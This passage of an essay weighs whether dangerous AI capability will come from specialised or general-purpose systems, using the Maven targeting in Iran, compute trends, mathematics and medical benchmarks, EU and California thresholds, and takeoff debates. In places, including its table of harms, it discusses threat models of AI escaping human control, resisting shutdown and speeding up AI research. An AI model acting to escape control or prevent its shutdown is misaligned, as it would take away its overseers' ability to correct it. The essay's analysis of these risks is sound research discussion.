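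The software most plausibly made things worse by speeding up targeting. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, on average. Many people were reviewing the targets and had prepared some well in advance, but the pace still left little time to check whether a building matched its database entry. Larry Lewis, a former American government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI which simply copies existing military tasks can speed up existing errors. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

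Mistakes like this also happen without AI. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. So we would need to know whether such disasters become more common, or larger, when armed forces use AI, not just whether AI was involved in one. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked at an earlier use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction, and found no evidence that the software had reduced harm. The rise doesn't prove that Maven was the cause, since other things about the campaign could have changed at the same time.

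The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command responded to Minab by tightening its procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence. That could well help if the AI compares old records with new images and someone acts on its warnings.

### A specialised product can contain a general model

Maven is a product with both specialised and general-purpose parts, so it is a less clear example of a dangerous narrow system than its one job, which involves killing people, suggests. Palantir built it on Gotham, a data platform that police forces and companies also use. The military has specialised computer-vision models that can compare satellite images for changes. Albergotti reports that Maven also takes in material from general-purpose language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which scans and summarises documents.

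A specialised product is software that a company sells for one purpose. It need not run on a specialised model, though people often assume it does. Ore-finding products mostly did until recently, but a prospecting platform that uses a language model to read old mining reports has a general-purpose model inside, as Maven does. A general-purpose assistant can also use a specialised model, for example by running a protein-design model for a biologist.

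Accounts differ on how much Claude did in Iran. The Decoder says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. If The Decoder's account is right, the war is partly evidence about general-purpose AI. If Claude only summarised documents, people and older kinds of software did most of the targeting.

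Claude was also replaceable, according to Palantir, the company that sells Maven. Its technology chief said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). This might mean that the language model never mattered much, or only that another one could do the same work. The government has other general-purpose models to choose from, and it acknowledged in a court case that it had used Grok, from Elon Musk's company, for strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*).

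A product's label is a poor guide to what kind of AI caused a harm. To use Maven as evidence that specialised models are dangerous, we would have to know what it could do with the language model switched off, though it may still be dangerous then. The early version in Somalia is a better example of narrow AI at war, because Project Maven started with software for analysing drone footage, years before the Pentagon had chatbots.

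### Which harms need a general system

Specialised systems can contribute to some kinds of mass harm but hardly at all to others, depending mostly on how much people or other machines would still have to do.

| Harm | What a specialised system could supply | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | A design, or a prediction of how an organism will behave | Skilled people, a laboratory, materials and a way to release it |
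| Mass killing in war | Targets, much faster than before | An armed force, weapons, and commanders who approve the strikes |
| Accident between automated systems | Decisions too fast for people to follow | Control over something vital, with no working way to stop it |
| Lasting repression | Recognition of faces, and sorting of messages | A government with police or soldiers who act on the results |
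| AI escaping human control | Very little | A system that understands people, writes software and carries out long plans |

Governments have killed on a huge scale without AI, and in war and repression they supply nearly everything except the software. This is the main reason to hesitate before calling a specialised system dangerous in itself. A critic could say that if people provide the weapons, the motive and the orders, the software is no more dangerous than a good map. The reply is to compare what those people could do with and without it. If a targeting system lets an army hit ten times as many places with the same staff, or a face-recognition system lets a small police force watch an entire country, the system has significantly increased the harm they can do.

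The death toll at Minab was well above California's threshold for a catastrophe, although the law does not cover a missile strike that people approved. The strike shows that a system can contribute to deaths on that scale without being able to escape, deceive anyone or want anything.

The usual example of an accident is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9% within minutes. *How might things go wrong even without an agentic AI?* cites it as an example of narrow systems acting too quickly for people to respond. Prices recovered most of the loss the same day, so the crash was far from a catastrophe. A similar failure in a system that controlled weapons might not be reversible, but people would first have to give a system that control, and they can decide not to.

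Biology is the strongest case for this view. A small group might be able to supply the missing steps, whereas only a state can supply an air force, and a disease could spread far beyond the place where someone released it. A general-purpose system could also change the danger most in biology, by doing the work of some of the skilled people. General-purpose models are now good at attacking computer networks, a task that once seemed to suit specialised AI as well.

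Loss of control, by contrast, would require a more general system. A protein model or a targeting system cannot notice that someone is about to switch it off, let alone prevent it. The distance to more general systems is therefore the right measure of how close this danger is.

### Why ore-finding is not on the list

A simple test of whether a specialised system is dangerous is to imagine it perfect at its job and ask who could do what with it. A perfect biological design tool would be alarming, because anyone who had it would lack only the practical steps for making a biological weapon. By contrast, a perfect ore-finding model would locate every deposit on Earth, which would save mining companies a lot of money on drilling and lower the price of some metals.

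Although uranium is the obvious worry, a better map would not help a group turn it into weapons material, which is the step that stops most groups from building a nuclear weapon. That step takes a large industrial plant that is hard to build and hard to hide. A shortage of ore is not the main obstacle, because countries already buy and sell uranium.

Mining can do other kinds of serious harm. Waste from mines poisons rivers, and armed groups fight over minerals. A map of every deposit could make both problems worse in some places, but someone would have to dig the mines first, which takes years.

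## The view that danger will come from general-purpose systems

Many researchers expect dangerous abilities to be concentrated in general-purpose systems, which attract most of the money and computing. A perfect biological design tool would still be alarming, but it would not be their main concern. If they are right, even a careful survey of specialised tools would miss the main source of danger. A copper deposit found by a specialised system would be irrelevant to how close dangerous AI is, and a new protein model would matter mostly because a general-purpose agent could use it.

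Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the danger comes from systems that combine autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a broad range of tasks) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. A Go program is highly competent but narrow, and a chatbot that answers a question and then waits is general but not autonomous. Aguirre thinks people can govern the risks from tools like these but could not control a system that had all three properties at a superhuman level.

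Breadth matters because escaping human control or running a major attack takes many kinds of work, so a system's worst necessary skill can matter more than its best one. Aguirre, in *At the threshold*, a chapter of the same essay, points out that a system needs about 97% reliability at each step of a 20-step task to succeed even half the time (0.97²⁰ is about 0.54). If a system is 99% reliable at each of 19 steps but only 10% reliable at the last, which is a different kind of work, its overall chance of success is about 8%. Making it perfect at the other 19 steps would raise that only to 10%.

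The calculation assumes that one failure ends the attempt, but an agent that notices its mistakes can try again. A human accomplice could also do the step that the system can't, so the argument is stronger for loss of control than for misuse.

### The bitter lesson, and what it leaves out

The usual starting point for this view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from trial, error and reward), looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

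His explanation is that when a researcher's computing power stays the same, the main way to improve a program is to add knowledge, such as a chess player's rules of thumb. This works, and researchers find it satisfying. But the cost of computing falls exponentially, so far more of it becomes available within a little more than the length of a typical research project. A method that can use the extra computing then overtakes the one full of expert knowledge, which has often become too complicated to benefit from it.

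Chess and Go both followed this pattern, and Sutton gives a less familiar example from speech recognition. In a competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, many entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods that did far more calculation beat them. Computer vision changed in a similar way, as researchers stopped writing programs to look for edges and cylinders and let neural networks learn what to look for.

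"The Bitter Lesson" is about general methods, chiefly search and learning, though people often cite Sutton's essay as if it predicted that general-purpose systems would win. AlphaZero is about as pure an example of the lesson as exists, yet each finished player could play only one game. Applied to mining, the lesson implies that ore-finding software will eventually do better with more data and computing and fewer hypotheses from geologists, but it doesn't imply that a chatbot will find the ore.

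Language models also fit Sutton's view poorly, because they learn from what people have written. He wanted agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he doubted that language models were the right route to intelligence.

Getting from general methods to general-purpose systems takes two more steps, one of which is about cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a general model costs $1 billion and people use it for 10,000 kinds of task. The training then costs $100,000 per kind of task. If a specialised model costs $2 million to build, covering the same tasks separately would cost $20 billion. The developer of the general model can also improve performance on all 10,000 by releasing a better version, while somebody has to pay to upgrade each specialised model separately.

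The other step is transfer, or using what a system learned on one task to do better on another. For example, a model that has learned to program can check a statistical claim in a medical paper by writing a short program, and one that has read both chemistry and patent law can answer a question that needs both. If transfer is strong, training on more subjects makes a system better at each of them, and specialists miss out on that benefit. If it is weak, a general system is just a collection of separate skills, and specialists have no reason to fall behind. Comparing the two kinds of system on the same tasks is a reasonable way to test how strong transfer is.

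### Where the computing goes

One part of the argument is easy to check: whether general systems get most of the computing. Researchers measure the computing used to train a model by counting arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 500 trillion trillion. Developers often keep these figures secret, so there may well be larger runs that outsiders haven't been able to estimate.

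Biology has some of the largest specialised models. In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale announced a protein model trained with just over 10²⁴ operations. Its paper *ESM3* describes this as probably the most computing anyone had used on a biological model. Training Grok 4, a general-purpose model, took about 500 times as much.

ESM3 is a protein language model, which learns from biological sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. According to Epoch AI, the top protein language models use about ten times as much computing as models that predict one particular property of a protein, such as AlphaFold, which predicts structure. That would put the largest of these more specialised models at around 10²³ operations, thousands of times fewer than Grok 4.

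The gap in computing is probably growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The recent rate is 3.7 times a year for protein language models and 2.2 for more specialised protein models. If leading language models and the specialised protein models kept growing at these rates for two years, the gap between them would grow about fivefold. But there are few large biology models to measure, and the plausible range for the specialised ones is 1.1 to 7.4, so their computing might even be growing faster than that of leading language models.

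By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It also searched for models of that size in biology, audio and game-playing and found none. Only three of the 33 had a narrower purpose. All three were video generators, and the estimates of their training compute were speculative. The first model above 10²⁶ operations, Grok-3, appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

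So general-purpose systems use hundreds or thousands of times more computing than specialised ones, but this doesn't prove that they are more capable. AlphaFold transformed the study of protein structure with a tiny fraction of the computing a chatbot needs, because its makers chose a problem with excellent data and designed the model around it. Only testing the two kinds of system against each other can show which is more capable.

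### From AlphaProof to the Riemann hypothesis

The clearest such contest has been in mathematics. Each year the International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school-age mathematicians six problems, each worth seven points, over two sessions of four and a half hours each.

In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof worked in Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that an ordinary program can check every step. A language model suggested possible next steps, a search explored them, and Lean rejected any that didn't follow. Each proof that passed became a training example, much as AlphaZero learned from games against itself. On the contest problems, AlphaProof also generated variations of each problem and trained on them until it could solve the original.

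AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Its language model proposed additions to the diagram, such as an extra point or line, and a rule-based program worked out everything that followed from them.

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of the 42 points, which earned a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but AlphaProof took up to three days on the harder ones. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). The systems also couldn't read the exam paper, so people first translated the problems by hand into formal language.

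A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a general-purpose language model had scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, so nobody had to translate anything, and they finished within the students' time limit.

The result seems to favour general systems, though a little less clearly than the scores suggest, because Google had given its model a collection of good solutions and some general advice on how to approach Olympiad problems. Specialised systems had improved too. The start-up Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle, which wrote its proofs in Lean, had also solved five of the six problems. General systems had caught up with the best specialised system on score, and they could also do unrelated tasks such as writing a cover letter.

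In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's general-purpose AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in the programming language Lean. The day after its release, following several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

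AlphaProof's method therefore outlasted the idea of a separate AI system for mathematics. A general model learned to use the proof checker that AlphaProof had depended on. The most striking results came first from systems that could only do mathematics and, a little over two years later, from one that people also use to draft emails. Someone tracking specialised theorem provers in 2024 would have seen real improvement without foreseeing that the biggest result would come from a general model.

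### Medicine

General models also do well against medical products, at least on written tests. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath and colleagues, late 2025) compared two assistants that doctors use, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 1,000 test items came from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams, and HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors.

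The general models beat both clinical tools, and GPT-5 scored highest. The clinical tools lost marks for incomplete answers, poor communication and missing the context of a question. OpenAI makes GPT-5 and also created HealthBench, so it would be unwise to read much into the order among the general models. The result for the clinical tools is harder to dismiss, because they scored below all three general models, not only GPT-5.

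The clinical assistants are specialised products, but they also use language models, with medical literature attached, so this was not quite a comparison of general and specialised AI. The results suggest that adding medical sources to a language model helped less than using a better language model. They provide little evidence about software that reads scans, which mostly consists of models trained on one kind of image.

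General models started much further behind on images. *Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors and AI models on difficult scans. Experienced radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best model tested, 30%. About two months later, the same group reported 51% for Gemini 3 Pro, above the trainees' score. The test didn't include specialised scanner software, so it can't show which kind of system a hospital should buy. The results suggest that general models are weaker on images than on text, and that this weakness may not last.

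A general model can beat the specialised tools on a test and still be of little help to its users. In a randomised trial that Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, language models working alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of written medical scenarios. Members of the public using the same models identified one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The people using the models often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's answer.

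### Chess, weather and proteins

Chess is the plainest case on the other side. In August 2025 Google's data-science platform Kaggle held a chess tournament for general language models, which OpenAI's o3 won. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. Stockfish, the leading chess program, has a rating above 3,500. Under the standard formula, a player's expected score per game is

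expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating deficit ÷ 400))

A deficit of 2,300 points gives an expected score of about one point in half a million games. The rating scales for people and for chess programs don't match exactly, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the precise figure. Newer language models should play better than o3 did, but even one of grandmaster strength, rated 2,500, would score on average only about one point in 300 games against a program rated 3,500. Stockfish can examine millions of positions a second, far more than a model that reasons in sentences can.

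In weather forecasting, the machine-learning systems that overtook traditional methods were specialised. Google DeepMind's GenCast was trained on four decades of global records of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and twelve hours ago to predict the state twelve hours ahead, then feeds its prediction back in until it has a 15-day forecast. In *Nature* in 2024, Price and colleagues reported that it beat the leading European forecasting system on 97% of 1,320 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that system, put its own AI model into daily use in 2025. A chatbot asked about tomorrow's rain passes on a forecast from a system like these.

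Specialised models also still lead in protein structure, though they rely heavily on methods from language models. According to the podcast Latent Space, the team behind ESM3 began by hiding some of the amino acids in millions of protein sequences and training a model to fill in the gaps, as other researchers had done with words. The model learned facts about the proteins' structure that nobody had shown it, and it learned more of them as the team used more computing power. Its successor, ESMFold2, reportedly has the best results yet in predicting how proteins, especially antibodies, interact. This is an example of Sutton's lesson within a narrow system, since the method is general but the model is trained only on proteins.

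General systems can use specialised ones as tools. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) found that AI coding agents had matured in ways that make computational biology easier to get into. A general agent doesn't need to predict a protein's shape itself if it can install a program that does, run it and interpret the output. Similarly, it can play excellent chess by running Stockfish. Anyone with the agent then has access to the specialist's ability, even though the specialist is still better at the task than the agent alone.

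Surveys of specialised AI tools have started to include general-purpose systems. Epoch AI found 1,196 AI models for biology released since September 2024, counting research agents and the leading general language models.

### What separates the two groups

| Field | What the system works with | How a prediction gets checked | Stronger kind of AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Text and formal proofs | A program checks each step | General |
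| Written medical questions | Text | Answer keys and doctors' criteria | General |
| Chess | Board positions | Unlimited games with a clear winner | Specialised |
| Weather | Grids of numbers | Tomorrow's measurements, plus decades of records | Specialised |
| Protein structure | Sequences and coordinates | Public databases of known structures | Specialised |
| Prospecting | Grids of numbers, old maps and reports | Drilling, slowly and at great cost | Specialised for maps, general for reading |

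Whether a specialised or a general system wins seems to depend more on how much of the useful knowledge people have written down than on whether a computer can check its own work. General systems won in mathematics, even though a computer can check the work there perfectly. A mathematician draws on thousands of papers and on analogies between distant fields. Weather forecasting depends on measurements, and no amount of reading tells a forecaster what the wind over the Atlantic will do on Thursday. Speed matters as well, since chess rewards looking at enormous numbers of positions and a language model does that very slowly.

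Six fields is a small sample, and the same table could fit other explanations. This one at least predicts that general systems will overtake specialised ones first in fields where experts mostly read and argue, and last in fields where they mostly feed numbers into a model.

Prospecting falls between the two. Specialised models score squares on a map, which, like weather forecasting, is work with numerical grids. But they lack the weather model's advantages. A forecaster finds out every day whether yesterday's prediction was right, while an exploration company might drill only a handful of deep holes in a year. With so little feedback, background knowledge matters more, and much of it is in writing. The drill planner at Mingomba depended on geologists to say what kinds of structure might be underground, and a system trained on the geological literature might help with that.

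The division between specialised and general-purpose systems may also stop mattering, because language-model agents can now write and train machine-learning models. A mining company could ask an agent for a map of likely mineral deposits, and the agent could clean the data, pick a method, train a small model and test it on a region held back from training. The small model would be as specialised as ever, but the agent would be the impressive part. Another copper find would be a minor by-product of progress in agents, which people could measure more directly in other ways.

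### The commercial case for specialised systems

Some people expect companies to prefer narrow models to general ones. A small model built for one job answers faster and costs less to run. Its owner can test it more thoroughly, because it can go wrong in fewer ways. Software can now automate much of the work of building such models, so the advantage of building one big model and using it for everything has shrunk. On this view, a thousand narrow models would beat one general model at real business tasks, and companies would have little reason to deploy general models, which are riskier.

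The training costs given earlier can also be used to support this. If each use of the general model costs one cent more than the specialised one, the $2 million specialised model pays for itself after 200 million uses. It would be worth building for a bank that screens billions of transactions, but not for a firm that wants a few thousand contracts summarised. Belcak and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia similarly argued in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that most of the steps an AI agent takes are repetitive, and that a small model could do them for between a tenth and a thirtieth of the cost of a large one.

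This argument is convincing about costs but less so about danger. Nvidia's researchers still wanted a large general model available for the harder steps. Rare tasks also add up to a lot of work, and nobody will build a separate model for each. The danger doesn't depend on market share either. Even if narrow models handled 95% of the world's AI work, the general models handling the other 5% could include one able to attack a power grid.

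Developers normally fix a model's weights before they release it, but this was never a strong barrier to the model carrying out a long plan. Supporters of narrow AI sometimes cite it as a reassurance, arguing that a model with fixed weights can't remember which steps it has finished. However, an agent can keep notes in a file and read them back, and current agents work through long projects that way without any change to their weights.

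### How the law draws the line

Lawmakers in Europe and California have largely adopted the view that general-purpose systems need special attention. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risk of what people use them for, and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A specialised system that screens job applicants can face strict rules because of its use. An ore-finding model would presumably fall into the lowest tier, minimal or no risk, which the Act does not regulate. The Act also does not cover purely military systems such as Maven.

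The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data.

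The EU AI Act places stricter duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including testing for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can change that number as technology develops, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu.

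Three things happened to these rules in 2026:

- The EU amended the Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left the 10²⁵ threshold as it was.
- The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
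- The threshold itself came under pressure. In February a Commission note listed a review of it among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one.

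Using 10²⁵ operations to train a model was exceptional when legislators chose that threshold in 2023, but it is now ordinary for a large model. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. A threshold exceeded by that many models would no longer identify the few most capable. But if legislators raised it, a dangerous model could fall below it, because better training methods let developers reach the same abilities with less computing.

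California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. It covers only "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and design for a wide range of tasks, so a gigantic weather model would not count. Most of its duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year. Legislators expected the definitions to become outdated, and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

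The two laws show what legislators believed, partly on the advice of researchers who hold this view, but they are not evidence that the danger will come from general-purpose systems. The amount of computing also appealed to legislators as a measure because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do.

These thresholds fit loss of control quite well, since it would take a broad system, but they fit biology badly. ESM3, trained with just over 10²⁴ operations, is below both. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that a 2023 American executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences once they passed 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the order's limit for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That year Villalobos and Atanasov, of Epoch AI, looked at more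 than 360 biology models and found that fewer than 3% had any safeguards against misuse, although the most capable ones tended to have more.

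## The view that dangerous capability could arrive suddenly

A legal threshold only helps if developers and regulators notice a dangerous system before it does harm. Some researchers doubt that this will happen, because they expect the last years before such a system to look much like earlier years, with useful products, impressive demonstrations and experts who disagree about their significance. If they are right, nobody can count on a run of modest applications as a warning, and even five years without notable news wouldn't mean that danger was far off.

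People who say that dangerous capability could arrive suddenly sometimes mean that AI's abilities will jump, and sometimes that progress could be quite steady but never produce a sign everyone accepts that dangerous AI is close.

### No fire alarm

In his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued mainly that there will be no agreed sign that such AI is close. He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. Those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time, because people don't want to be seen panicking over nothing. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone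 else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky expects many warning signs from AI, but none that will make people comfortable reacting in the way a fire alarm does.

Yudkowsky also doubts that experts can tell how close they are. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. Yudkowsky chose cases where experts were too pessimistic, and experts can also be too optimistic, as Simon was in his chess forecast. But this doesn't undermine his point that not seeing how to do something feels the same to a researcher whether the answer is two years off or fifty.

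At one conference, Yudkowsky heard a panel of well-known AI researchers agree that AGI was very far away. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers. One answer was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, like the one about the trophy and the carry-on that Alexa got wrong. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60%, and within months a new one reached about 70%.

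The Winograd prediction came true, but only narrowly. The two years ended around the end of 2018, and in 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported a score of about 90%. The dishwasher was a far safer choice. Someone who can say what AI won't do in thirty years should find it easy to say what it won't do in two, and Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel's confidence wasn't based on a real model of future progress.

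A survey he cites supports the same point. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would overtake people. One group, asked about every occupation, gave machines a 50% chance within 121 years. Another group, asked about every task, gave the same chance within 44 years, although the two questions describe nearly the same event. Part of the gap may come from the survey's design, because the first group had considered a list of individual jobs before answering.

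Yudkowsky's most useful argument for judging specialised systems is that AI's first impressive successes will tend to be on the tasks whose difficulty people had overestimated the most, because people are unsure how much intelligence a task needs. When Deep Blue won at chess, we learned something about AI, but also that chess was easier than it looked. The same applies to ore. Yudkowsky says we would need records from a thousand Earths to know how long before AGI a milestone usually falls, and we have only one.

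Some of his forecasts have held up. He expected that, near the end, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a sensible conversation. AI now does both, and experts still disagree about how close AGI is. He was wrong to expect that the heads of major research groups would keep dismissing fears of extinction. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

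Universal agreement is also a very demanding standard for a warning. California passed SB 53 without it.

### How an ability could appear quickly

The claim that abilities themselves will jump needs a mechanism, and researchers have proposed at least three.

A system may be missing only one of the components it needs. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, a system that was 99% reliable at each of the first 19 steps and 10% reliable at the last succeeded about 8% of the time. If its developers raise the last step to 99%, the success rate jumps to 82% with no other change to the system. Anyone who had followed only the overall success rate would have seen it rise slowly towards 10% for years. The missing component might be a research breakthrough or something as simple as a better way for the system to keep notes.

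Partial ability may also be useless until it crosses a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of Atlantic crossings. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as a good ocean liner. Planes then got faster each year, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the necessary 1,600 miles. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in about 16 hours, some four times faster than the best liner, so more than a decade of steady improvement in planes produced a sudden jump in the record.

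The third mechanism is AI that speeds up AI research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers need 12 months for one step of progress, and that each new system helps them take the next step in 70% of the time the last one took. The steps take 12 months, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1 and so on, and the total never exceeds

12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

The first six steps take about 35 months, and under the formula all later steps, however many there are, fit into the remaining five. No real laboratory could do that, because running experiments and making chips take time. But progress could still become very fast before those limits applied. If each step instead takes 10% longer than the last, because the remaining problems are harder, progress slows down even though AI is helping. Whether progress speeds up therefore depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

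METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some evidence that AI is already a large help in AI research. METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Anthropic gave it access to internal data. Its main finding, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop it. A single doubling of speed is still far short of the runaway case, in which the speed must keep rising. Current models also remain weaker at the judgement research requires than at work a computer can check.

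### Christiano's reply

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano made the best-known case against a jump in capability. "Takeoff" means the change from AI that has little influence on the world to AI that has overwhelming influence. He argued that somebody will build a very powerful system before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one, because many companies are trying and the weaker system would already be worth a fortune.

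Christiano turned this into a testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output has recently grown by around 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19% a year. So Christiano expects several years of growth at about six times the present rate, which everyone would notice, before growth gets any faster. People often call his view "slow takeoff", which is a little misleading, since he expects AI to transform the world sooner than his opponents do. They expect the world to look fairly ordinary until shortly before the end.

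The long record of economic growth mostly supports him. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The only apparent cases were before 3000 BC, and the figures for that period are largely guesswork.

Those who expect a jump often cite Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees, and suggest that a small change to the brain unlocked general intelligence. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, so it left easy improvements in those abilities unmade. AI developers constantly select for useful abilities, so they should find such improvements early. This is a good answer as long as developers know what to look for, but selection doesn't help them find a component nobody has thought of.

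Economic output also responds slowly to new AI capabilities. A model could find a flaw in a power grid's software long before hospitals, builders and farms had changed enough to raise the world's growth rate. AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, but world output has not come close to doubling in four years. Either the dramatic growth is still to come and will still serve as a warning, or an AI system can be extremely capable without a visible effect on the economy.

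Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Slow adoption as a warning

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect gradual change, which is that people take time to adopt new technology. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do it. A factory owner who bought an electric motor gained little until he had redesigned the factory. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, some people try them, and eventually whole organisations rearrange their work, with each stage moving at its own pace. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products". In another essay, he and Kapoor deny that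 any "capability threshold" will lead to sudden impacts.

If they are right, a leap in what models can do would affect the world gradually, and people could respond to early accidents while they were still small. As with Hinton's radiologists, this is more reassuring about jobs than about misuse. It also doesn't cover a system that causes trouble inside the laboratory that trained it, before its release. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually "at first", but argues that this doesn't mean AI will resemble earlier technologies later on.

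### What earlier technologies did

Whether technologies usually jump is partly a question of record. AI Impacts went looking for discontinuities, which are jumps in a measure of progress far larger than its earlier trend predicted. The researchers expressed each jump in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new value − value the trend predicted) ÷ usual progress per year

If a record normally rises by 2 metres a year and suddenly lands 40 metres above its trend, the jump is worth 20 years. In 38 trends, Grace and her colleagues found ten events that clearly beat a century of earlier progress. Some examples:

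| Measure | Record before | Event | Record after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallest structure | 13 metres | Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | 62.5 metres |
| Greatest height reached by a man-made object | About 1 mile | Germany's Paris Gun, First World War | 25 miles |
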